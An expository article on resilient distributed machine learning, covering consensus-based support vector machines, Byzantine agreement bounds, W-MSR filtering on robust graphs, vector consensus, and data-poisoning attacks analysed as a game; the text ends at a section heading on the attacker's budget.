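# Resilient distributed learning with adversarial nodes: secure support vector machines and Byzantine-tolerant consensus

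## Learning over a network when some nodes lie or fail

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many computers, called nodes. Each node has its own examples, such as a hospital's scans or a sensor's readings. It uses them to work out model parameters, then sends those parameters to other machines without sending the examples. Resilient distributed learning deals with nodes that crash, hold corrupted data or send false numbers. This is difficult because a recipient can't verify from the parameters alone how the sender computed them.

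Forero, Cano and Giannakis (2010), in *Consensus-Based Distributed Support Vector Machines*, cite communication overhead, the scale of the problem and privacy as reasons to leave the data where they are. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in their survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, add limits on storage and memory, and point to self-driving cars and robot swarms, where a central computer is often too expensive. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, observe that spreading the learning across nodes also leaves the system more exposed, because every node is one more place to attack and nobody can guard all the nodes of a large network at once.

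### Servers, peers and graphs

In the simpler arrangement, a central server sends the current model to every node. Each node returns a correction based on its own data, and the server averages the corrections, updates the model and repeats the process. Messages are easy to compare because they all pass through the server, but the server is also a bottleneck, and training stops if it fails.

A peer-to-peer network has no server. Each node keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with a few other nodes until the copies agree, a state called consensus. No single failure stops the training, but no node sees all the messages, and Yang and colleagues judge that this generally makes defence harder. They call systems with a server "distributed" and systems without one "decentralized", and warn that other authors use the two words interchangeably or with the meanings reversed. For instance,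 Zhang and Zhu's "distributed" support vector machine runs on a peer-to-peer network.

A graph describes which nodes can exchange messages, with an edge joining each pair that can. Nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. A graph is connected if a path of edges links every pair of nodes, and fully connected if an edge joins every pair. If the network has a server, the number of bad nodes a method can tolerate depends only on the total number of nodes, but among peers it also depends on the graph.

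Each node usually computes a gradient. A loss function takes the model's parameters and a set of examples and returns a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. If all nodes hold the same number of examples, the average of their gradients equals the gradient for the pooled data, so averaging works well when every node is honest.

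Honest nodes can send very different gradients. Suppose the model is a single number $w$, and one node's data give the loss $(w-1)^2$ while another's give $(w-5)^2$. At $w=3$ the gradients are $4$ and $-4$. They cancel because $w=3$ minimises the sum of the two losses, although each node alone would move away from it. This difference between honest nodes' data is called heterogeneity. A recipient who sees only the two gradients cannot tell whether they came from two honest nodes with different data or from one honest node and one liar. A defence that discards unusual messages will therefore discard some honest ones.

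### The linear support vector machine

Much of the early work on attacks in this setting concerns the linear support vector machine, which sorts examples into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each example is a list of numbers $x$, and the model computes the score $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $x$ and $b$ is an offset. The model assigns the example to class $+1$ if the score is positive and to class $-1$ if it is negative. The points with score zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

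If some boundary separates the training examples without error, usually many do. The support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. If we scale $w$ and $b$ so that the nearest examples on either side score exactly $+1$ and $-1$, the strip, or margin, has width $2/\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. The smallest $\|w\|$ therefore gives the widest margin. The examples on the edges of the strip are the support vectors, and deleting any other example leaves the boundary unchanged.

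Real classes overlap, and then no boundary is free of errors. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to this case. Finding the boundary with the fewest errors is NP-complete in general, which in practice means that no known method does it efficiently on large problems. They therefore penalised each offending example by how far it strays, not by the mere fact that it strays. In the version now standard, the penalty is the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-z)$ with $z=y(w\cdot x+b)$, where $y$ is the example's label. An example on the correct side and outside the strip costs nothing. One inside the strip costs a little even if its class comes out right, and the cost rises in a straight line from there. Training solves

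$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

The constant $C$ controls the trade-off between errors and margin width. A small $C$ allows some errors in exchange for a wide margin. As $C$ grows without limit, the solution becomes the error-free one, if one exists, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes.

A support vector machine with a large $C$ fits corrupted data as closely as clean data, as an example with four points on a line shows. Suppose the points at 0 and 1 have label $-1$ and those at 3 and 4 have label $+1$. With $C=1$ or more, the boundary lies at 2, halfway across the gap. Now suppose an attacker moves the point at 3 to 1.5 without changing its label. If $C$ is 8 or more, the solution still separates all four points, but the boundary shifts to 1.25, so new points between 1.25 and 2 change class. With $C=1$, the boundary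 stays at 2 and the solution misclassifies the moved point.

In the distributed version, each node solves this problem on its own examples, under the constraint that neighbours end up with the same $w$ and $b$. This constraint spreads what each node learns to all the others, including anything it learns from tampered examples.

### Four kinds of bad node

The mildest failure is a crash, in which a node works correctly until it stops, then sends nothing. The other nodes lose its data and may waste time waiting for it, but they receive no false information.

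When someone poisons a node's data by altering its examples or labels, the node still runs the prescribed algorithm but feeds false information into the model. Zhang and Zhu study this attack, which is dangerous partly because such changes are hard to detect during training. The attack is limited because the node can send only what the algorithm would produce from some set of data, and it keeps adjusting to its neighbours' messages as an honest node does.

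Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, call a node "malicious" if it abandons the algorithm and sends one false value to everyone. It can ignore what it receives, repeat the same number for ever, or pick a new number each round to suit the attacker, but it cannot send different values to different neighbours. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, call this restriction the local broadcast model. It is a natural assumption where a radio signal reaches every listener in the same form.

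A Byzantine node may also send different values to different neighbours in the same round, such as 100 to one and $-100$ to another, and several Byzantine nodes may coordinate. The name comes from a 1982 parable about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Byzantine behaviour can also be accidental, as when a faulty circuit garbles each outgoing message differently. Since the definition allows any behaviour, a guarantee against $f$ Byzantine nodes also covers $f$ nodes of the milder kinds, but a result proved for malicious nodes may fail against Byzantine ones.

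### The attacker as a player

The Byzantine model assumes nothing about what the bad nodes are trying to achieve, whereas a game-theoretic analysis specifies the attacker's goal and the actions available to it. In a two-player game, each player chooses a strategy, and the two choices together determine the outcome for each. Here the players are a learner, who chooses the model's parameters, and an attacker, who chooses how to corrupt the data.

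Suppose the learner can train in way A or way B, and the attacker can corrupt node 1 or node 2. Under A, the model makes 10 errors if the attacker corrupts node 1 and 8 if the attacker corrupts node 2. Under B, it makes 14 and 6 errors, respectively. The learner wants few errors and the attacker wants many. A player's best response is the strategy that gives that player the best result against a given choice by the other. The learner's best response is A if the attacker corrupts node 1 (10 errors rather than 14) and B if the attacker corrupts node 2 (6 rather than 8).

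A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the example, it is A together with an attack on node 1, which gives 10 errors. If only the learner switches, the errors rise to 14, and if only the attacker switches, they fall to 8. The game is zero-sum because one side's loss is the other's gain, and a Nash equilibrium in such a game is also called a saddle point. The number of errors is lowest over the learner's choices and highest over the attacker's, like the middle of a saddle, which is the lowest point along the horse's back and the highest from one flank to the other. By playing A, the learner guarantees at most 10 errors, whatever the attacker does.

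That assurance covers only the attacks included in the game. Zhang and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the network, but they cap the total change he can make to the data at each node. The game does not include nodes that send arbitrary messages, so the equilibrium gives no protection against them.

### Five nodes and one liar

Peers reach agreement by averaging their values, and a single bad node can control the result. Suppose five nodes are fully connected. In every round, each honest node replaces its value with the plain average of its own value and the four it receives. The honest nodes start at 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose average is 2.5. The fifth node always sends 100.

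After one round every honest node holds $(1+2+3+4+100)/5=22$. After the next it holds $(4\times 22+100)/5=37.6$, and after the third about 50.1. The distance to 100 shrinks by a fifth each round, so the honest nodes hold about 89.5 after ten rounds and 98.9 after twenty. They hold identical values from the first round on, so agreement among them does not show that the result is correct.

The outcome depends on which kind of bad node the fifth one is:

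| The fifth node | What it sends | Where the honest nodes end |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed from the start | Nothing | 2.5 |
| Poisoned data | Starts at 100, then averages like the rest | 22 |
| One false value to all | 100 in every round | 100 |
| Byzantine | 100 to two nodes, $-100$ to the other two | Two at 20, two at $-20$ |

The poisoned node does its damage only once, because it then updates along with the others. The constant sender never changes its value, so only the other nodes adjust. In the Byzantine case, the two pairs of honest nodes are 40 apart after the first round and stay 40 apart, so they never reach consensus.

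Yang and colleagues call the constant strategy "lazy" and point out that it works on networks in general, and that two nodes using it with different values prevent consensus. For example, on a line of four nodes with a liar at each end, one sending 0 and the other 100, the two honest nodes between them settle at about 33 and 67. The claim about consensus does not quite apply to the fully connected case with equal weights, where all honest nodes receive the same list and would settle together on the midpoint of the two false values.

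A server that takes plain averages is no safer. If the honest gradients add up to $g$ and there are $M$ nodes in all, one bad node that knows $g$ can send $Mg'-g$ to make the average any $g'$ it chooses. Yang and colleagues concede that such a large message may give the attacker away, as a 100 would among values from 1 to 4. But a fifth node that always sent 5 would be less conspicuous and would still draw the others to 5. The usual defense is to discard the most extreme values before averaging.

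### Counting bad nodes and lost accuracy

Such repairs can be compared on two measures. The first is the number of bad nodes that a method tolerates, written $f$. Some results count bad nodes in the whole network and others count only those among each honest node's neighbours, and the two counts can differ greatly. On a ring of 300 nodes where every third node is bad, the network has 100 bad nodes but each honest node has only one bad neighbour. The designer must also choose $f$ in advance, usually without knowing the true number of bad nodes, and Yang and colleagues describe it as typically a crude upper bound.

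The other measure is how much accuracy is lost by adding the protection. For a classifier, the natural measure is its risk, the share of test examples it gets wrong, which needs to be compared both with and without an attack. Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier with a server and 20 nodes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With four Byzantine nodes, plain averaging failed, while the protected methods lost some accuracy but still worked. With no Byzantine nodes, every protected method did worse than plain averaging, though some only slightly. The protected methods were still configured for four Byzantine nodes, so anything they screened out came from honest nodes.

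## Agreement among nodes that include liars, 1980 to 2013

Discarding extreme values before averaging is older than distributed machine learning. It comes from the design of fault-tolerant computers, in which several processors have to act on the same clock time or sensor reading even if one of them is broken. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that the honest nodes among $n$ can be certain of agreeing despite $f$ Byzantine ones if $n\ge 3f+1$, and that no method works with fewer nodes. According to Microsoft's page on the paper, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could cope with one fault.

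Agreement here requires each honest node to draw up a list with one entry for every node in the network. All honest nodes must end with the same list, and the entry for each honest node must be the value that node holds. The shared entry for a liar can be anything. Any fixed rule for combining the entries, such as taking their median, then gives all honest nodes the same answer.

### Why three nodes cannot withstand one liar

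Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, recast the problem as a story about a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. Suppose there are two lieutenants, the order is either "attack" or "retreat", and each lieutenant tells the other what he heard. Consider three cases:

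1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. The commander is loyal and orders both to retreat. Lieutenant 1 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was "attack". Lieutenant 2 must retreat.
3. The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and both report truthfully what they heard.

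In case 3, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from his colleague, just as in case 1, so he has to attack. Lieutenant 2 hears exactly what he heard in case 2, so he has to retreat. The two lieutenants therefore do different things, although both are loyal.

More rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep sending whatever fits the false story. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal reasoning like this, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the formal proof of 1980, which allows any number of rounds. The impossibility extends to larger groups. If some method let $3f$ nodes tolerate $f$ liars, three generals could each simulate $f$ of those nodes and so tolerate one traitor, which the proof rules out.

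Four nodes, one of them a liar, can reach agreement in two rounds. Every node sends its value to the other three and then passes on what it heard from each of them. An honest node gets three reports of any other node's value, one direct from the sender and two relayed, and records the majority, or a default if all three differ. If the sender is honest, the liar can falsify only one of the three reports. If the sender is the liar, both relays are honest, so all three honest nodes hold the same three reports and record the same value.

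The method needs $f+1$ rounds to handle $f$ liars, and the number of messages grows quickly. In the version by Lamport and colleagues, sharing one node's value takes 156 messages when two of the seven nodes are liars, and 3,609 when three of ten are.

### Relays and signatures

So far, every node could reach every other directly. In a sparser network, some messages must pass through other nodes, which may alter them. Agreement then also depends on the graph's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal cuts it into separate parts. If only $2f$ nodes connect two parts, $f$ of them may be liars, and when half pass on one value and half another, the nodes on the far side cannot tell which half to believe. With a connectivity of $2f+1$, any two nodes have $2f+1$ routes between them that share no relay. At most $f$ of these routes contain a liar, so most copies of a message sent along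 all of them arrive unaltered. Agreement among Byzantine nodes therefore requires at least $3f+1$ nodes and a connectivity of at least $2f+1$.

Digital signatures remove the first of these limits. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. In case 3 above, the lieutenants would exchange the signed orders, see the commander's signature on both "attack" and "retreat", and know that he is the traitor. They could then follow the same fallback rule, such as retreating. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors, as long as they can reach one another without going through a traitor.

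A signature shows who sent a number but not whether the number is true, so a node with poisoned data can sign a false value and pass every check. The median of the agreed list is certain to lie within the range of honest values only if honest nodes are a majority, which requires $2f+1$ nodes. Microsoft's page on the 1980 paper gives $2f+1$ nodes as enough with signatures, but the paper itself proves agreement on the list for any number of nodes.

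### Approximate agreement

Lamport and colleagues show that requiring only nearly equal values does not lower the number of nodes needed. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could always agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time was near either hour would know what to do, and one whose time fell in between could ask his colleague. That would solve the original problem, which has no solution for three generals when one is a traitor.

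Approximate agreement allows a much simpler procedure. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) gave one for fully connected networks with at least $3f+1$ nodes. In each round, every node sends its current value to all nodes, including itself, then sorts the $n$ values it receives and discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest. Its new value is the average of the smallest remaining value and every $f$-th value after that. Nodes don't have to relay messages or keep a record of earlier rounds.

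The new values stay within the range of the honest ones. There are at most $f$ liars, so a false value higher than every honest value is among the $f$ highest, and the node discards it. The same holds at the low end. Any false value that survives must lie between two honest values, which limits the damage it can do.

The range also shrinks, which is easiest to see with four nodes, one of them a liar. Let the honest values be $a\le b\le c$. A node that receives these and one false value discards the highest and lowest of the four and averages the middle two. Whatever the liar sends, one of the middle two is $b$, and the other, $y$, lies between $a$ and $c$, so the new value is $(b+y)/2$. Two honest nodes can differ only in $y$, so their new values are at most $(c-a)/2$ apart.

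The liar can hold the process to exactly that speed. If the honest nodes are at 0, 6 and 10, it can send $-50$ to the first and $50$ to the last. The first then moves to 3 and the last to 8, so the range falls from 10 to 5. Ten rounds of halving bring it below 0.01. With more honest nodes the range shrinks faster. Dolev and colleagues prove that each round divides it by at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-2f-1}{f}\right\rfloor+1,$$

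where the brackets mean rounding down. This equals 2 for four nodes and one liar, and 8 for ten nodes and one liar.

All this assumes that messages arrive by a known deadline. In an asynchronous network, where a message may take any length of time, a node cannot distinguish a slow neighbour from one that has failed. It is then impossible to guarantee that the nodes will reach exact agreement if even one is faulty. The method of discarding and averaging still works, but Dolev and colleagues' asynchronous algorithm requires more than $5f$ nodes.

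### Filtering with neighbours only

Large networks are rarely fully connected, and their nodes seldom have the map they would need to send copies along separate routes. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a rule that uses only the values of a node's neighbours. They call it Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. In each round, an honest node does the following:

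1. It sends its value to its neighbours and collects theirs.
2. Among the values strictly above its own, it discards the $f$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$.
3. Among the values strictly below its own, it discards the $f$ lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$.
4. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. The weights add up to 1, and none of them may fall below a fixed positive number.

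A node never discards its own value and ignores at most $2f$ neighbours. With $f=0$, the rule is the ordinary weighted average.

In the earlier five-node example, the honest nodes start at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the liar always sends 100. If the honest nodes use W-MSR with $f=1$ and equal weights, the node at 1 discards 100 but has no lower value to discard, so it averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and moves to 2.5. Each of the other three discards 100 and 1, averages 2, 3 and 4, and moves to 3. In the next round, the node at 2.5 moves to 2.875 while the others stay at 3. That node covers three-quarters of its remaining distance to 3 in each round, so all four converge to 3.

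The honest nodes agree, and the result lies within their original range. But the honest average was 2.5, so the filter has restored agreement at the price of some accuracy. Had the liar sent $-100$, they would have settled at 2. The other kinds of bad node give these results:

| The fifth node | Plain averaging | W-MSR with $f=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed from the start | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Starts at 100, then follows the rule | 22 | 3 |
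| Sends 100 in every round | 100 | 3 |
| Sends 100 to the nodes at 1 and 2, $-100$ to those at 3 and 4 | Two at 20, two at $-20$ | 2.5 |

In the last row, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks to a third of its size each round. The honest values end exactly at their average only because the two lies happen to balance.

A false value within the honest nodes' range can be more effective than an extreme one. If the fifth node always sends 4, the starting value of one honest node, the honest values become 2.5, 3, 3 and 3.25 after one round and settle at about 3.08. The honest node that starts at 4 keeps the false 4 because it is no higher than its own value.

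The filter can also reduce accuracy when no node lies. Suppose all five nodes are honest and start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their average is 4, but under W-MSR with $f=1$ they converge to 3, because the nodes with lower values discard the 10 as suspect.

LeBlanc and colleagues consider any result within the range of the honest nodes' values acceptable in some uses. For example, if all working sensors measure the same temperature and differ only slightly, any value in their range is a fair estimate. LeBlanc and colleagues apply similar reasoning when each node starts from the number that minimises its own loss. A weighted average of those numbers estimates the best common choice with a bounded error. The bound is of little use if the starting points are far apart. Later work added gradient steps to such filters so that the nodes could keep using their data.

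### Why high connectivity is not enough

W-MSR can fail to reach agreement even when no node is bad. In a line of nodes whose values rise from one end to the other, with $f=1$, each interior node discards the values of its only higher and only lower neighbours, and each end node discards the value of its one neighbour, so no value changes. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies the rule to groups of robots, notes the same danger for robots with too few neighbours.

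More neighbours do not necessarily help. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a network has two groups, and each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to one node in the other. Suppose each group has 50 nodes, one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, and $f=1$. Each node receives one value that differs from its own and discards it, so the two groups never agree. Yet the network has a connectivity of 50, so the nodes could reach agreement despite 24 liars if they sent copies of each message along separate routes.

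A better choice of local rule would not solve this. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) considers every rule that computes a node's next value from its current value and the messages it has just received, and that never leaves the range of the honest values. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the graph for such a rule to succeed against $f$ Byzantine nodes. The condition is that, after any set of at most $f$ nodes is removed, for any two disjoint, non-empty groups of the remaining nodes, at least one group contains a node that receives messages from at least $f+1$ remaining nodes outside its group.

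To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that it fails for two groups, with every node in the left group at 0 and every node in the right group at 1. Any remaining nodes hold values in between. The removed nodes are the liars, and they send $-5$ to the left group and $6$ to the right. A node on the left then receives at most $f$ honest values above 0 and at most $f$ false ones below it. It must not rise in case the values above 0 are the false ones, and it must not fall in case the values below 0 are, so it stays at 0. By the same reasoning, each node on the right stays at 1, and the next round begins the same way.

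Vaidya and colleagues also prove the converse, that nodes can reach agreement whenever the condition holds. Each node drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. The condition implies that there are at least $3f+1$ nodes and that each hears from at least $2f+1$ others. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) had already established both requirements. The condition also rules out many well-connected graphs. The corners and edges of a cube form a network with a connectivity of 3, which would be enough to tolerate one liar if nodes could relay messages. But if the two groups are opposite faces, each corner has only one neighbour in the other group, and tolerating one liar requires two. Hypercubes of higher dimension fail in the same way, however large their connectivity.

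### Robust graphs

LeBlanc and colleagues express the requirement in terms of a property they call robustness. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two disjoint, non-empty groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. A larger $r$ lets outside information enter one of the groups through more links at once.

A $(2f+1)$-robust graph is enough for W-MSR to reach agreement when every honest node has at most $f$ bad neighbours. If the honest nodes with the highest honest value form one group and those with the lowest form another, robustness guarantees that at least one group contains a node with at least $2f+1$ neighbours outside its group. If that node is in the top group, at least $f+1$ of those neighbours are honest and have lower values. The node discards only $f$ lower values, so at least one remains and pulls its value down. Only bad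 nodes can send it higher values, and it discards all of those. By the same argument, a node like this in the bottom group moves up. The full proof uses groups of nodes near the top and bottom, since the extreme values need not be equal.

When there are at most $f$ malicious nodes in the entire network, each of which sends the same false value to everyone, a weaker property suffices. A graph is $(r,s)$-robust if, for any two such groups, either every node in one of the groups has $r$ or more neighbours outside it, or at least $s$ nodes in the two groups together do. With $s=f+1$, the bad nodes cannot be the only ones through which new information could enter. The conditions for W-MSR are then as follows:

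| Bad nodes | Condition on the graph |
|---|---|
| Malicious, at most $f$ in the network | $(f+1,f+1)$-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| Malicious, at most $f$ among each honest node's neighbours | $(2f+1)$-robust: sufficient; $(f+1,f+1)$-robust: necessary |
| Byzantine, with either way of counting | Still $(f+1)$-robust without the bad nodes, whichever they are: necessary and sufficient |

The last row gives the condition that Vaidya and colleagues found for Byzantine nodes counted over the whole network. The gap in the middle row matters in practice because designers usually aim for $(2f+1)$-robustness. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that this threshold cannot simply be lowered by one, because for every $f$ above zero, W-MSR fails on some $2f$-robust network. But some networks below the threshold work.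 Four fully connected nodes are only 2-robust, yet they tolerate one Byzantine node because any three that remain are still 2-robust.

### Checking and building such graphs

A graph's robustness is harder to compute than its connectivity because robustness is defined over all pairs of disjoint groups of nodes. There are 90 such pairs with five nodes, about 1.7 billion with 20 and about 100 trillion with 30. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the search into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems without listing every pair, but the worst cases remain slow. Spectral conditions, which use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph, are easier to check and appear in later work on training.

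The alternative is to build a graph whose robustness is known from the start. An $(r,s)$-robust graph stays $(r,s)$-robust when a new node is linked to any $r+s-1$ of its nodes, according to *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides presenting the results of LeBlanc and colleagues. For plain $r$-robustness, $r$ links are enough. A designer can therefore start with five fully connected nodes, which are 3-robust, and add 95 more with three links each. The resulting network of 100 nodes has 295 links, compared with 4,950 if fully connected, and W-MSR works on it as long as no honest node has more than one bad neighbour.

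A network needs many more links to be as robust as its size allows. No graph with $n$ nodes can be more than $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, because if we split the nodes into two halves, no node has more neighbours than that on the other side. A network of five nodes can therefore be at most 3-robust. A fully connected network of five nodes has ten links, and it stays 3-robust if we remove any one of them, but not if we remove two.

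*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) addresses this problem for general $r$, building $r$-robust graphs with the fewest possible links on $2r-1$ and $2r$ nodes, the two sizes for which $r$ is the maximum robustness. In 2025, Lee and Panagou extended the question to $(r,s)$-robust graphs. Earlier work had found the minimum number of links for $(2,2)$-robust graphs, which protect against one malicious node, but its results did not extend to higher levels of robustness. Lee and Panagou still describe the general structure of robust graphs as an open problem.

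### From single numbers to vectors

A model has many parameters, so the nodes training it must agree on a list of numbers, or vector. Applying the filter to each entry separately keeps that entry within the range of the honest nodes' values, but the resulting vector may be unlike any that the honest nodes could have produced by averaging.

Suppose there are seven nodes. Two hold $(1,0,0)$, two hold $(0,1,0)$, two hold $(0,0,1)$, and the seventh is a liar that sends $(0,0,0)$. In each position, the seven vectors have two ones and five zeros. The nodes discard a one and a zero and average the other five values, which gives $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.2)$. The entries of every honest vector add up to 1, so the entries of any weighted average of honest vectors do too. The entries of this result add up to only 0.6, so they could not be the probabilities of three outcomes, even if the honest vectors were.

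The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Staying inside the hull of the honest nodes' vectors is especially useful for linear classifiers, because if every honest node's classifier gets an example right, so does every classifier in the hull. A classifier that only keeps each parameter within the range of the honest nodes' values may still get that example wrong.

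Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, determined how many nodes this stronger guarantee requires. For vectors with $d$ entries in a fully connected, synchronous network, exact agreement within the honest hull is possible if and only if

$$n\ \ge\ \max\bigl(3f+1,\ (d+1)f+1\bigr).$$

For vectors with one or two entries, this is the old bound of $3f+1$ nodes. With three or more entries, the required number of nodes grows with the length of the vector.

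The reason is geometric. Suppose one node may be lying and all nodes have the same list of vectors. Since nobody knows which vector is false, the result must lie in the convex hull of the others whichever one we leave out. With four nodes and three entries per vector, the vectors may be the corners of a tetrahedron. Leaving out one corner leaves the opposite face, and no point lies on all four faces. With five nodes, a suitable point always exists. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ nodes can be too few for the same reason, and $d+2$ are needed. The example with seven nodes therefore had a safe answer, but filtering each entry separately did not produce it.

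Vaidya and Garg show that in asynchronous networks, even approximate agreement within the hull requires at least $(d+2)f+1$ nodes. Mendes and Herlihy worked on the same problem in the same year. For networks that are not fully connected, *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (Vaidya, 2013) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the graph, but the two differ when the vectors have more than one entry.

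The number of nodes required is large even for small models. Spambase, a public collection of e-mails often used to test spam filters, describes each message with 57 numbers, so a linear classifier for it has 58 parameters, counting the offset. Exact agreement within the honest hull then requires 60 nodes to tolerate one liar and 119 to tolerate two. With a million parameters, tolerating a single liar would require more than a million nodes, so methods for training models of that size can offer only a weaker guarantee.

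## The distributed support vector machine and its attacker as a game, 2010 to 2018

Nodes that train a classifier together must agree on parameters that fit all their data. Averaging separately trained classifiers does not generally give the classifier that the pooled data would give. Forero and colleagues showed how nodes can reach that classifier by exchanging parameters with their neighbours over many rounds. Their method assumes that every node is honest, and Zhang and Zhu chose it as their attacker's target.

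### One problem split among the nodes

Let $V$ be the number of nodes, and write $C_l$ for the constant that weighs errors against margin width. Each node $v$ keeps its own copy of the parameters, $w_v$ and $b_v$, and the network as a whole solves

$$\min\ \tfrac12\sum_v\|w_v\|^2+VC_l\sum_v\sum_n\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_{vn}(w_v\cdot x_{vn}+b_v)\bigr)$$

subject to $w_v=w_u$ and $b_v=b_u$ for every pair of neighbours. When all copies agree, the first sum is $V$ times $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, so the losses need the same factor $V$ to keep the original balance. In a connected graph, agreement between neighbours means agreement everywhere, and the solution is the same as for a single machine that holds all the examples.

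No node can solve its share of the problem alone, because the constraints link it to its neighbours. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) replaces each constraint with a penalty for disagreement and adjusts the penalties after every round.

### One round of training

Write $r_v$ for the list that contains $w_v$ and $b_v$. Each node also keeps a second list of the same length, $\alpha_v$, called a multiplier. It starts at zero and accumulates the node's past disagreements with its neighbours. A constant $\eta>0$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries*, set out the round, which amounts to four steps:

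1. **Local quadratic program.** The node looks for the $r=(w,b)$ that minimises
$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+VC_l\,(\text{hinge losses on its own examples})+2\alpha_v\cdot r+\eta\sum_{u}\Bigl\|r-\tfrac12(r_v+r_u)\Bigr\|^2,$$
where $u$ runs over its neighbours. The last term pulls the node towards the midpoints between its own previous parameters and theirs. In practice, the node solves an equivalent problem with one unknown per example, each between 0 and $VC_l$. An example whose unknown comes out as 0 has no influence on the result.
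2. **Parameter update.** From these unknowns, the node calculates its new $r_v$ directly.
3. **Broadcast.** It sends $r_v$ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
4. **Multiplier update.** It adds $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\sum_u(r_v-r_u)$ to $\alpha_v$.

A message contains one number per parameter, however many examples the node holds. For Spambase, that is 58 numbers.

The two losses from the introduction, $(w-1)^2$ at one node and $(w-5)^2$ at another, illustrate the method when they replace the support vector machine's objective and $\eta=1$. Each node starts at its own best value, 1 or 5, so the midpoint is 3. The first node minimises $(w-1)^2+(w-3)^2$ and moves to 2, while the second moves to 4. Their multipliers become $-1$ and $1$. Over the next two rounds, the nodes move to 2.5 and 3.5, then to 2.75 and 3.25. The gap halves each time, and both nodes approach 3, which minimises the sum of the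 losses.

The multipliers make the nodes settle at the value that minimizes the total. Each disagreement between two nodes is added to one node's multiplier and subtracted from the other's, so the multipliers always add up to zero. Once the nodes agree, the pull toward the midpoints disappears and each node's own gradient equals $-2\alpha_v$. The gradients therefore also add up to zero, which is the condition for a minimum of the total.

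Forero and colleagues prove that the linear version converges to the centralised classifier. If a node crashes but the others stay connected, they converge to the classifier for the remaining data. If the network splits, each part continues with the data it has. The method also tolerates random noise in the messages, including noise that nodes add to protect privacy.

### Where a misled neighbour enters

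A neighbour's parameters shift the midpoint in a node's next local problem, which affects one round, and also enter the node's multiplier, which is a running total across rounds.

Because of the running total, one node that never changes its value can determine the result, as with plain averaging. Suppose the second node in the example ignores the algorithm and sends 9 in every round. The first node starts at 1, moves to 3, 5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.1, and ends at 9. Its multiplier keeps growing until the disagreement is gone, so its own data cannot keep it from reaching 9.

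Poisoned data do less damage. If the attacker changes the second node's loss to $(w-9)^2$ but the node still follows the algorithm, the two nodes settle at 5 instead of 3, and the first node's data still count for half. Zhang and Zhu's game deals only with this kind of attack.

### The attacker's budget and costs

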